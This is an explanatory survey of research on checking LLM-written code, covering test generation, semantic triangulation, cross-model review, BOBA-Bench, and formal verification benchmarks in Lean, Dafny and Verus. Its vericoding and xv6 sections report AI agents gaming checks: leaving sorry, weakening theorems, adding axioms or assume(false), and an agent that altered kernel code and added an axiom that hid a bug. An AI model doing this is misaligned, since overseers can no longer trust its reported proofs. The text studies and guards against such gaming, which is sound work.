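A model that has written a faulty program still has that program in its conversation when it is asked for tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this matters. They had five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, attempt Python tasks from three public benchmarks, ten times each. They kept only programs that ran without crashing but failed at least one of the benchmark's own tests, and excluded those that failed more than half because such faults are easy to find. If several programs remained for a task, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

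The models then wrote tests either in the same conversation as the faulty program, as a programmer might ask an assistant to do, or in a new conversation with only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct one. Tests written in the same conversation detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new one. The difference was statistically significant for all five models.

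Further comparisons showed that seeing the code was the problem. Even in a new conversation, models that saw both the description and the faulty program had a fault detection rate 13.2 percentage points lower than models that saw only the description. The rate was only another 1.9 points lower for models that saw just the code, so models that can see the code seem to rely on it and make little use of the description. The gap remained when the researchers asked models to summarise the code first, reason step by step, or question their own tests.

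To detect a fault, a test must use an input on which the program goes wrong, which the researchers call triggering the fault, and it must expect the right answer. The original test of `split_bill` triggers the fault, because it splits £10.00 among three people, but doesn't detect it, because it expects £3.33. In the experiment, tests written without the code often triggered fewer faults than the others but still detected more, probably because they expected the right answers more often. Konstantinou and colleagues did not check this explanation directly.

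Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, found a much wider gap between triggering faults and detecting them. They collected 73,785 faulty programs written by language models and excluded 43,272 that almost any test input would expose. From the rest, they kept the hardest fault for each task, 6,066 in total. Model-written tests triggered between 32% and 39% of these, depending on how the researchers selected the tests, but detected only 1% to 2%. Nearly all the triggered faults went undetected because the tests expected the wrong answer. When the researchers hid the code and had models work out the expected answers from the description, detection improved by about 6.6% on average, which still left most of the triggered faults undetected.

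Both studies used faults chosen because they were hard to find, so detection rates for ordinary mistakes are probably much higher. The comparison between the two ways of writing tests is more informative than the percentages.

A model that writes tests without seeing the code can't copy a wrong answer from it, but can still misread the request a second time. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests written this way missed about three quarters of the selected faults.

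Writing tests without seeing the code helped even when the descriptions were poor. On one benchmark, tests written from three weakened versions of each description had fault detection rates 10.6 to 14.0 points higher than tests written with the code in view. However, the researchers still used the benchmark's correct programs to determine which tests were right, so the experiment didn't cover cases where nobody has settled what the program should do.

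### Checking a program against its inverse

Another way to avoid a repeated mistake is to give the model a different problem whose answer must be consistent with the first. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*. In the bill example, the second problem could be to calculate the total from the list of shares. A model would probably write a program that adds the shares up. Given three shares of 333 pence, it returns 999. The bill was 1,000, and this mismatch between the two programs reveals the lost penny.

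The comparison must map each possible behavior of a program for the first problem, right or wrong, to exactly one possible behavior of a program for the second. It must also map correct behavior to correct behavior. Two wrong programs then match only if their mistakes correspond exactly.

A small calculation shows why comparing programs from different models can help. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 30% of the time, makes one mistake 60% of the time and makes another 10% of the time. If two of its programs agree, the chance that they are right is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.6² + 0.1²), or about 20%. Now suppose a second model has the same percentages, but its common mistake is the first model's rare one, and vice versa. If a program from the first model agrees with one from the second, the chance that they are right is 0.3² / (0.3² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.1), or about 43%.

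Dai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, some transformation of this kind always beats plain agreement on average. Two of the assumptions are that some mistakes are more common than others and that correct answers don't become much rarer in the transformed problem. The proof doesn't identify a transformation that works for a real model, so the researchers chose transformations by intuition and then tested them.

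Their main example is a contest problem that GPT-4o solved only 7% of the time. A program receives a string with some letters replaced by question marks. It has to fill them in so that the letters of a second string appear in order, though not necessarily side by side. For "a?a" and "ab", the answer is "aba". The model's most common mistake appeared 23% of the time, so a vote would have chosen it. The researchers' tool works as follows:

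1. A model restates the problem in two new ways. One version asks for every valid way to fill in the question marks. The other supplies the first string and a completed result, and asks for every second string that could have led to that result.
2. The model writes several programs for each version.
3. The tool compares programs in pairs, one from each version, and keeps a pair only if they agree in both directions. If the first program lists "aba" as an answer for "ab", the second must list "ab" among the strings that could have led to "aba".
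4. The tool uses the surviving program that lists all the answers to check programs for the original problem, and rejects any program whose answer isn't on the list.

In the example, this procedure rejected the common mistake and selected a correct program. Across two sets of contest problems and three models, all from 2024 or 2025, triangulation raised the probability of selecting a correct program by 24% compared with using model-written tests, model-written specifications and paraphrased versions of the problem. It was also the only method that worked consistently on problems with several valid answers, where correct programs can disagree and split the vote.

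Dai and colleagues assume that the request is unambiguous. The model also writes the transformed problems, so it can repeat a misreading in all of them. In the bill example, adding up the shares doesn't determine whether the restaurant writes off the leftover penny or, if it doesn't, who pays it.

### One model reviews another's draft

Code review needs no second problem, only a reader who looks for mistakes. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which they call Codex after the tool it ran in. They used 116 medium and hard contest problems. One model wrote a draft, and then either the other model or the same one read the problem and the draft and returned a final program. Reviewers could not run any code. The table shows the share of final programs that passed the hidden tests:

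| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review helped Codex a great deal, whereas Codex's review made Claude's programs worse. But Claude was also a much better programmer, which alone could explain the pattern. Reviewers had to return a whole program, so they could ignore the draft and solve the problem themselves. Claude working alone did slightly better than Claude reviewing Codex, at about half the cost per problem. When Codex reviewed Claude, the result fell between what the two models achieved alone, as one would expect if Codex sometimes replaced a good draft with its own attempt. In one case, it replaced a working program with a new design that failed.

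The two reviewers also had different numbers of mistakes to find. Codex's drafts included 33 failures, of which Claude corrected 26 while breaking five programs that had worked. One of the 26 corrections only removed formatting that had kept the scoring program from reading the answer. Claude's drafts included ten failures, of which Codex corrected three while breaking 13 working programs. Claude also corrected only three of its own ten failures, so the rest may have been hard for both models.

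Self-review could achieve most of the improvement. Codex corrected 21 of its 33 failures when it reviewed its own drafts, which accounts for 12.9 of the 18.1 points gained when Claude reviewed them. The remaining 5.2 points could come from Claude's greater ability as easily as from its different mistakes. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate the effect of which model reviews which from the effect of the gap in ability. A clearer test would have models of about equal ability review their own drafts and each other's.

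### Two reviewers and 150 planted errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured reviewers by the errors they reported, which avoids the problem of reviewers writing their own solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each. In the main comparison, reviewers saw only the finished text, and a program matched their findings to the planted errors.

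One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two separate Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). The difference was statistically significant.

However, a single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Song therefore compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, leaving out one text for which a review had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of the remaining 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. A team might find nearly as many errors by using the better reviewer twice as by mixing models.

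The results for code alone are less favourable to a second model. Song scored single reviews by F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. On code, Claude scored 40.7%, compared with 29.8% for GPT-5.4 under the same instructions and 37.2% when GPT-5.4 also saw the original request. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 40.7% under the same instructions and Claude scored 24.5%. Ten pieces of code are too few to establish that Claude reviews its own code better than GPT-5.4 does. But the 56.7% for the mixed pair covers all three kinds of text, so the figure for code could be different.

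The measurements also have weaknesses. The matching program could credit a reviewer for naming the right line even if the review described a different problem. It also searched for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in one of the rounds behind the main comparison were in English. It may therefore have missed some of Claude's findings. Three rounds of Claude reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the published comparison uses one of the best combinations. Song has no raw output for the Claude reviews. A separate set of Claude's self-reviews had to be discarded because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files.

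### Mistakes that later work builds on

A missed mistake does more damage when other code depends on it. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied this with BOBA-Bench, a benchmark they built at Amazon. It contains 280 chains of 20 requests each, based on the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the requests one at a time, each in a new conversation, and must build on the code it left after the previous one. After each request, hidden tests by the projects' developers check the code, but the agent never learns the results. A chain is complete if the final code passes all the hidden tests.

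Ten agents completed an average of 51% of the chains. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 67%, and Claude Opus 4.8 did worst, with 39%. The same agents completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time. Much of the difference arises because an agent with a 95% chance of success on each request has only a 36% chance of getting 20 right in a row. But agents sometimes repaired an earlier mistake before the end of the chain.

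Unnoticed mistakes also made later requests harder. After one, agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than when they attempted the same requests on the developers' code. Who had written the earlier code hardly mattered. When agents' own earlier code had passed the hidden tests, they did only about one percentage point worse on it than on the developers' code.

Agents usually submitted their work once their own tests passed. Cuadron and Gupta found that these tests barely lowered the chance of a missed mistake, which fits the poor results for tests written after the code.

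### Reviewers that barely beat a coin toss

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether a second agent would catch errors that the agent writing the code had missed. They took 109 wrong solutions by each of the ten models and paired each one with a correct solution to the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 solutions without knowing which model had written them. Reviewers could write and run tests, and had up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of running time for each solution. They were right 53% of the time, while a reviewer that accepted everything would have been right 50% of the time.

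This average combines lenient and strict reviewers. The four Claude models, two GLM models from Zhipu AI and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong solutions, while the three OpenAI models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Depending on the model, reviewers rejected the wrong solution and accepted the correct one in only 4% to 19% of the pairs.

By Aksu's formula, an acceptance from such a reviewer is only weak evidence that a program is correct. No model's acceptance rate for correct solutions was more than 15 percentage points above its rate for wrong ones. A reviewer that accepts 77% of wrong solutions therefore accepts at most 92% of correct ones, and its acceptance multiplies the odds that a program is correct by at most 0.92 / 0.77, or about 1.2. If half the programs are correct to begin with, at most about 54% of the accepted ones are correct.

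Changing the reviewer mostly changed how strict the review was. The three OpenAI models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong solutions, but only 37% to 52% of those by other models. They also rejected 45% to 61% of other models' correct solutions, compared with 14% to 34% of their own. The stricter reviews therefore caught more mistakes mainly by rejecting more code, correct or not, so the acceptance rates for wrong solutions alone overstate the case against letting a model review its own code. Most of the lenient reviewers treated their own code much like other models' code, though Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong solutions and 75% of those by other models.

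The reviewers had a hard task, partly because the wrong solutions came from agents that considered them finished. The agents had probably already fixed many of the obvious mistakes, and Han's model predicts that a second check of the same kind will catch a smaller share of the mistakes that remain.

Second, language models wrote the requests from the developers' tests, and no human has reviewed them. If a request omitted a detail that the hidden tests require, a reviewer could not know that a solution lacked it. Cuadron and Gupta tried to prevent this by having three families of models compare every request with its tests. Each wrong solution also has a correct counterpart from the same model, so that model was able to meet the hidden requirements, though perhaps sometimes by luck.

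### What one message from outside adds

Agents did better when they received information the models could not supply themselves. In another experiment, whenever a request failed its hidden tests, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 percentage points for individual models. Starting again on the same code without the message did not help, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the gain.

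The repairs also increased the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 percentage points, and added 47 to 294 model calls per chain. Many mistakes remained. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 fixed about 30% of their failures after one message and 54% to 59% after eight. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as repeating the bare message three times.

When Cuadron and Gupta rejected one in ten correct submissions at random, completion fell by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them removed most of the gain. The strict reviewer models rejected almost half of the correct solutions and also accepted many wrong ones. A team that replaced the hidden tests with one of these models would probably lose most of the gain.

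Cuadron and Gupta suggest that users can provide the message themselves by trying each feature before asking for the next, which should reveal a crash or a missing function. But the hidden tests also check details that few users would try, so a user who reports only that something is wrong will probably gain less than the eight-point average.

### How similar different models' mistakes are

The value of a second model depends on how often it misses the same errors as the first. In Song's published counts, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude also found. If their results had been independent, they would have found about 24 errors in common and about 96 in total, rather than 35 and 85. The correlation between their results, calculated from these counts, is about 0.31, close to the 0.3 in Han's example.

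Two reviews by the same model were somewhat more alike than two reviews by different models. Of the planted errors that at least one of two Claude reviews found, both found 52% on average. The figure was 46% for a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review, and 37% for Claude and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last figure may be low partly because that model found fewer errors. When Song added Gemini 2.5 Pro to the mixed pair as a third reviewer, the share of errors found rose only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

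BOBA-Bench shows a similar pattern when models write code. On the first attempt, all ten agents failed on 16% of the chains, and all ten succeeded on another 16%. Cuadron and Gupta calculated that if the agents had failed independently, there would be fewer than one such chain. They also found that stronger models solved more of the hard requests, but not different ones.

Research outside programming suggests that shared mistakes may become more common as models improve. Song cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time. With four options, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

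*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities grow, and that models acting as judges favour answers from models similar to themselves. Kohli's nine judges, worth about two independent votes, are further evidence of shared errors, but they did not judge code either. The size of these correlations may be different for code, because a program can go wrong in many more ways than the answer to a multiple-choice question.

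### What the checker sees, runs and compares

The experiments differ in what the checker could see, whether it could run the code, and where its idea of the right answer came from:

| Method | What the checker saw | Could it run the code? | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written after the code | The request and the code | Only to fix tests that did not run | The model that wrote the code |
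| Tests written from the request | The request | Only to fix tests that did not run | The same model in a new conversation |
| Semantic triangulation | The outputs of programs for related problems | Yes | Agreement between programs by one model |
| Review of contest programs | The request and the draft | No | The reviewer's reading of the request |
| Review in BOBA-Bench | The request and the code | Yes | The reviewer's reading of the request |
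| Failure messages in BOBA-Bench | The code's results on hidden tests | Yes | The projects' developers |

Running the code helped the BOBA-Bench reviewers surprisingly little. They ran working tests of their own in 94% to 98% of reviews, and counting only those reviews changed no result by more than two points. Running `split_bill` shows that it returns three shares of £3.33, but the reviewer still has to judge whether that is right. Running code is more useful when the failure is obvious, such as a crash, or when the reviewer has a reliable answer to compare the output with.

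Hiding information from a model that checks code can help or hurt. A model that writes tests does better without seeing the code, because it can't copy the code's mistakes. A reviewer has to see the code, but some researchers have tried hiding the request. Song found that this raised F1 by 2.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but lowered it by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these differences for significance, and the texts contained errors that a reader could often notice without the request. A reviewer who doesn't know the request can't tell whether well-made code does what was asked.

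None of the experiments in the table had one model write the code and a different model write the tests from the request alone, which looks like the most promising combination. The second model could not copy the first model's code, and it might interpret the request differently. Konstantinou and colleagues list independent models for test generation as future work.

Only the failure messages drew on decisions people had already made about what the code should do. The developers had recorded those decisions in their tests, so a single bit of information from the tests could correct an agent when its own tests and other models had failed to. New software has no such tests until somebody writes them. If a model writes them, a person still has to check at least some of the expected answers, such as whether three shares of £3.33 settle a £10.00 bill.

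## Benchmarks of machine-written proofs against a given specification

Suppose the restaurant has decided who pays the odd penny and somebody has written the rule in Lean. A model then has to supply a function and a proof that it follows the rule. Lean's kernel checks the proof, so a mistake that several models share can't get the function accepted. This helps only if models can find proofs. In September 2025, nine models between them solved about a quarter of the Lean tasks in the largest benchmark of this kind. By October 2026, scores on several smaller benchmarks were close to 100%, and two researchers had used AI agents to verify a small operating system.

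### One task, from specification to verdict

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, use "vericoding" to mean writing code and a proof from a formal specification. One of their Lean tasks is to add two binary numbers. Each number is a list of zeros and ones that starts with the units, so `[0, 1, 1]` stands for 6. The task defines `valid_bitstr`, the condition that a list contains only zeros and ones, and `str2int`, which converts a list to an ordinary number. The rest looks like this, with shorter variable names:

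```lean
def add (v w : List Int) : List Int := sorry

theorem add_spec (v w : List Int) (hv : valid_bitstr v) (hw : valid_bitstr w) :
    valid_bitstr (add v w) ∧
    str2int (add v w) = str2int v + str2int w := by sorry
```

The model replaces the first `sorry` with a function and the second with a proof that, for any two valid lists, the function returns a valid list whose value is the sum of theirs. A script searches the model's text for known ways of cheating and inserts the text into the original file, which Lean then checks. If Lean accepts the file, the model has solved the task. Otherwise the model receives the error messages and can change both the function and the proof. It gets ten attempts on this group of tasks and five on all others.

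A verifier's acceptance means little if the model can skip the proof or change what has to be proved. The model could leave a `sorry` in the proof, weaken the theorem, or add an axiom that assumes what it has to prove. In Dafny or Verus, it could write `assume(false)`, after which the verifier accepts anything. Bursuc and colleagues reject these placeholders and prevent the model from editing the specification. They also worried that a model might comment out a requirement by opening a comment in the gap before it and closing it in the gap after it, but no model tried this.

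*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter safeguard. It freezes everything up to the end of the theorem's statement. Lean's comparator tool then rejects any proof that contains `sorry` or depends on an axiom outside an approved list.

*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) reports that agents tend to weaken what they have to prove, or add unsound assumptions, if this makes a proof compile, which is a good reason for such guards. A verifier can also report success because it had nothing to check. The forum post *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark* describes 26 new tasks for SPARK, a version of the language Ada designed for verification. Its writer once made the mistake of accepting a success with nothing checked, and now fails any submission for which the verifier generated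 no checks.

### Why success depended on the language

The vericoding benchmark contains 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. About 1,600 did not survive compilation and quality checks. Bursuc and colleagues report another 4,006 Lean tasks separately, because their weaker specifications allow more trivial solutions. On the remaining 6,900 or so, nine models achieved these rates:

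| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

In both Dafny and Verus, a solver does most of the proving. But Verus checks Rust programs, which store each number in a fixed amount of space, so the model must prove that no calculation produces a number too large to fit. Verus is also newer, so models have seen fewer examples of it.

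In Lean, the model has to write the proof itself. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models had learned Lean mostly from mathematical theorems, which differ from proofs about code. A person writing a Lean proof can see what remains to be proved after every step, but the models received feedback only a few times per task.

The three sets of tasks are not identical, and language models translated many of the specifications from one language to another. However, *AlgoVeri* (2026) compared the languages on the same classical algorithms with matching specifications, and models again did best in Dafny, which has the larger trusted base.

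Bursuc and colleagues also gave models a plain-English description of some tasks alongside the formal specification. This did not significantly improve the results.

### How far scores rose in 2026

The 2025 rates are now mainly of historical interest, although *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (May 2026) still used them as its baseline. Most of the newer results are for smaller benchmarks. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has 189 Lean tasks, each with a program, a formal specification and tests. CLEVER has 161 Lean tasks adapted from HumanEval, and NTP4VC has 600 proof obligations from existing verification projects.

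In some experiments, the model receives the program and writes only the proof. In others it writes both, which is more work but lets it choose a program that is easy to prove correct.

Ganguly and colleagues supplied the program. Their system, EasyProver, uses Anthropic's Fable 5 model without extra training. An agent splits a proof into smaller statements and gives them to other agents, which can split them further. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents. EasyProver can also try to prove a statement false, and a task counts as resolved if EasyProver proves the statement either true or false.

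Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, asked for both the program and the proof. They tested coding agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on CLEVER. The table shows how these results compare with earlier ones:

| Benchmark | What the model wrote | Earlier result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | Proof | 3.6% proved in one attempt (Ye and colleagues) | 100% resolved (Ganguly and colleagues) |
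| NTP4VC | Proof | At most 3% proved | 99.5% resolved (Ganguly and colleagues) |
| CLEVER | Program and proof | 8.7% | 67.9% to 92.3% of tasks with a sound specification (Sosso and colleagues) |

These gains don't depend entirely on the largest models. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) trained a model with eight billion parameters, which proved 68.8% of the Verina tasks. When *WybeCoder* (2026) asked models to write both the program and the proof on Verina, its methods raised the success rate, which also counts disproofs, from 15% to 55% with a small amount of computing. Ganguly and colleagues did not test Fable 5 without their system of agents, so their result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model.

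A score for resolved tasks can include programs that don't match their specifications. According to Ganguly and colleagues, an earlier system from the company Harmonic resolved 183 of the Verina tasks, proving 160 programs correct and proving that the other 23 disagreed with their specifications. Ye and colleagues had tested all the specifications, and at least two people had reviewed every task. Trying to find proofs therefore exposed mismatches that tests and human reviewers had missed, though someone still had to decide whether the program or the specification was at fault.

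Harder tasks are far from solved. Ganguly and colleagues had a model write Rust programs for programming puzzles, translated the programs into Lean, and had another agent write specifications. As with Verus, the proofs must handle fixed-size numbers, loops and out-of-range list positions. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled statements within 30 minutes each. It proved 84.1% of those about edge cases but only 31.0% of explicit contracts, which state what a function requires and guarantees. The 943 statements it left unresolved could be true or false.

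### What it means when nobody finds a proof

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, measured how often this uncertainty remains after a program has passed its tests. They used Verina and a 153-task version of Stanford's *VeriBench*, another Lean benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 received each specification and wrote one program. If it compiled and passed the tests, the same model had 50 attempts to prove it correct. If those failed, it had another 50 to prove that the program broke the specification on some input. The table shows the number of programs with each outcome:

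| Outcome | Verina, Claude | Verina, GPT | VeriBench, Claude | VeriBench, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |
| Failed a test | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Passed the tests, proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Passed the tests, proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the tests, neither proved | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |

On Verina, more than half of the programs passed every test but had no proof that they were correct or incorrect. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of these programs are probably correct, as were all the ones they inspected, but they point out that a user has no machine-checked reason to trust them.

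Whether a proof was found depended heavily on the search. EasyProver later settled every Verina task with a newer model and many more agents, although it worked on the benchmark's own programs rather than new ones. Amrollahi and colleagues expected stronger provers to leave fewer programs unsettled. In their experiment, if a team had treated every missing proof as a bug, most of the code it rejected would have been correct. A proof that a program breaks its specification is much stronger evidence of a bug, because it identifies a specific input that the team can examine.

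VeriBench still seems difficult. Its full release has 884 tasks and also requires agents to write the specification. An agent based on GPT-5.4 produced Lean files that all compiled, but only about 24% of their theorems had proofs without `sorry`.

### Bugs that the repositories' tests missed

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that adding tests can't show that a program is correct. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, the chance that it passes 1,000 random tests is (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. A proof covers every input that the specification allows.

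They support this with six real bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark based on problems in open-source Python projects. In each case, the faulty code passed its project's tests. The researchers wrote a Lean specification for each bug, with a median length of 28 lines, and proved that the repaired code met it and the original did not.

One of the bugs was in SymPy, a mathematics library. A function was meant to generate the rearrangements of a list in which no item stays in its original position, but it compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the original. This makes no difference if the list is already sorted. But given `[1, 0]`, the function accepted `[1, 0]`, with neither item moved. The specification requires every accepted rearrangement to differ from the original list at every position, so this input alone proves the code wrong.

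The six cases show that short specifications can separate faulty code from repaired code in widely used software, but not that somebody would have written those specifications in time to catch the bugs. The researchers already knew about each bug and based the specification on its public report. They chose the six from about 20 attempts, some of which relied on assumptions that did not fit the rest of the project. Once somebody thinks of the SymPy requirement, a test with a few unsorted lists would also expose the fault. The SymPy specification is also incomplete, since a function that rejects every rearrangement would satisfy it.

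The Lean code is also a hand-written model of the relevant Python code, so a proof about the model applies to the Python program only if the two behave the same way.

### An operating system verified in 102 days

Nearly all these tasks involve single functions, but researchers have begun to build benchmarks from larger projects. In Lean4Commit0, introduced in *P³* (2026), models receive formal specifications for real GitHub libraries and must write the code and proofs. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) uses whole Lean repositories, and models may not add axioms.

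The largest result so far comes from a research project outside any benchmark. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small operating system used by students at MIT. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or 240 for every line of the kernel, and took 102 days. It covers several processors working at once, interrupts and power failures.

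The earlier proof of seL4, which has a similar amount of code, took 20 person-years. The comparison is rough because the two proofs cover different properties and computers. As another human baseline, *FM-Agent* (2026) reports that FSCQ, a verified file system that handles one operation at a time, took several researchers about a year and a half.

The main theorem describes what can appear on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a list of permitted errors. The theorem is about the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the C compiler. The trusted base still includes the Rocq checker and a formal description of the computer. A system that prints nothing would also satisfy the theorem, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 to confirm that it responds.

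They did not have to read the 1.6 million lines, because Rocq checks them. They could also take less care over most of the intermediate specifications for individual functions, because if one is too weak, a later proof that depends on it fails. This greatly reduces what people have to inspect, but only for behaviour that the main theorem covers.

The agents still needed a lot of help. Their instructions were about three times as long as the long paper that describes the project. They were good at detailed proofs but poor at choosing the concepts to base them on. For example, one agent tried to prove facts about the file system in terms of individual disk blocks until the researchers made it define files and directories. Three parts of the project took three attempts each, with the researchers discarding the agents' work and giving more precise instructions. When one agent could not complete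 a proof, it changed the xv6 code and added an axiom that hid a bug it had not noticed.

The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6. One let a file with too many links crash the system. The work also exposed a fault in the official formal description of the RISC-V processor, which is part of the trusted base. The researchers found this fault because they couldn't complete a proof about memory. An unfinished proof can therefore point to a real fault, but it may lie outside the program.

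### Valid proofs that missed the intended requirement

Near the end of the project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to archive the documents for all finished parts. It replied that the proof that files survive a crash was not finished. The theorem assumed that the computer restarted each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it proved nothing about files that users had saved. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They later corrected the theorem.

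Benchmark scores have the same limitation. Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of CLEVER's 161 specifications to be faulty, and the benchmark's creators accepted all the findings. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful vericoding solutions and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations. These solutions met the specifications as written, but the specifications did not capture the intended tasks.

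*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes how this can affect a working program. AI agents wrote and verified security software in SPARK, at an estimated cost 20 to 40 times lower than before. In one program, an agent swapped two fields in the calculation of an encryption key. The program passed every proof obligation, so the formal specification must have contained the same swap or not specified the order. The program also completed its opening exchange with OpenSSH, separately written software for secure connections. The mistake became apparent when the first encrypted message failed.

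## Experiments on writing and checking specifications

In most of those benchmarks, the model received a specification that someone else had written. New software has no specification, so a team may ask a model to write one too. A proof can't show that this specification expresses what people wanted, so researchers who study model-written specifications need another standard to judge them against, and their results depend heavily on which standard they choose.

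### Three ways to score a specification

A formal specification usually has two parts. The precondition defines which inputs the program must handle, and the postcondition defines how the output must relate to the input. One task in Verina, the Lean benchmark by Ye and colleagues, is to remove the item at position k from a list. Positions start at zero, so a list of five items has positions 0 to 4. The correct precondition is therefore that k is less than the list's length.

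Suppose a model writes "less than the length minus one" instead. This precondition excludes position 4, so a program could meet the specification yet fail to remove the last item. If the model writes "less than the length plus one", the program has to handle position 5, where there is nothing to remove. One valid input exposes the first mistake, and one invalid input exposes the second. Example outputs can test a postcondition in the same way. For the list `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]` and position 2, the specification should accept `[1, 2, 4, 5]` and reject `[1, 2, 4]`.

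Both right and wrong examples are necessary, because a specification that accepts everything passes every test that uses right examples, and one that rejects everything passes every test that uses wrong ones. *Spec-Harness* (2026) therefore gives separate scores for accepting wrong examples and rejecting right ones, in both the precondition and the postcondition. Papers define "complete" differently. In *CodeSpecBench* (2026), a complete specification rejects all the wrong examples, whereas Ye and colleagues call a postcondition complete if it accepts every right answer.

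The typical Verina task has only five right examples and twelve wrong ones, so a specification could pass them all and still be wrong on other inputs. A third method is to compare the specification with a reference written by an expert. *CLEVER* (2025) requires a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a hidden reference. Such a proof covers every input, but the method works only if the reference is right and the description has just one reasonable reading.

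### What the scores measure

The table shows the best results on three sets of short programming tasks:

| Benchmark | What counted as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Verina | Agreement with the reference, by proof or by tests | 52.3% (OpenAI's o3, in 2025) |
| CLEVER, original results | A proof of equivalence to the reference | 3 of 161 |
| CLEVER, Sosso and colleagues | A proof of equivalence to the reference | 67 of 161 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
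| COINS | Proofs that the specification accepts every right example, and no proof that it accepts a wrong one | 46 of 164 (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) |

These figures make models look worse at writing specifications than they probably are. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, built COINS to separate the quality of a specification from the difficulty of proving things about it. Each task had ten wrong input–output pairs and an average of about 756 right ones. A model had to prove in Rocq that the specification accepted each right pair, which is much easier than proving that a whole program meets the specification.

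Even so, the proofs were the main obstacle. Yang and colleagues also scored specifications that experts had written and reviewed, and the best model could complete the proofs for only 50 of those 164. Its own specifications scored 46, so the method could hardly have distinguished them from the experts'. For all six models, no specification that passed all the right examples failed on a wrong one. Yang and colleagues conclude that such specifications are usually precise enough, at least for simple tasks. But a specification failed on a wrong example only if a model noticed and could prove that the specification accepted it, so some weak specifications may have passed. The models had also seen a correct program for each task, which nobody has when the software is new.

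On CLEVER, the difficulty lay in the reference specifications. Claude's agent could prove its specification equivalent to the reference for 67 of the 161 tasks. When Sosso and colleagues instead counted any reasonable reading of the description, the total rose to 159. The agent itself decided which readings were reasonable, and the researchers inspected its reasoning. Many of the other specifications could not be proved equivalent because the reference was faulty. But for 13 tasks the reference was sound and the model had read the description differently, most often in how it treated inputs at the edge of what the function should handle.

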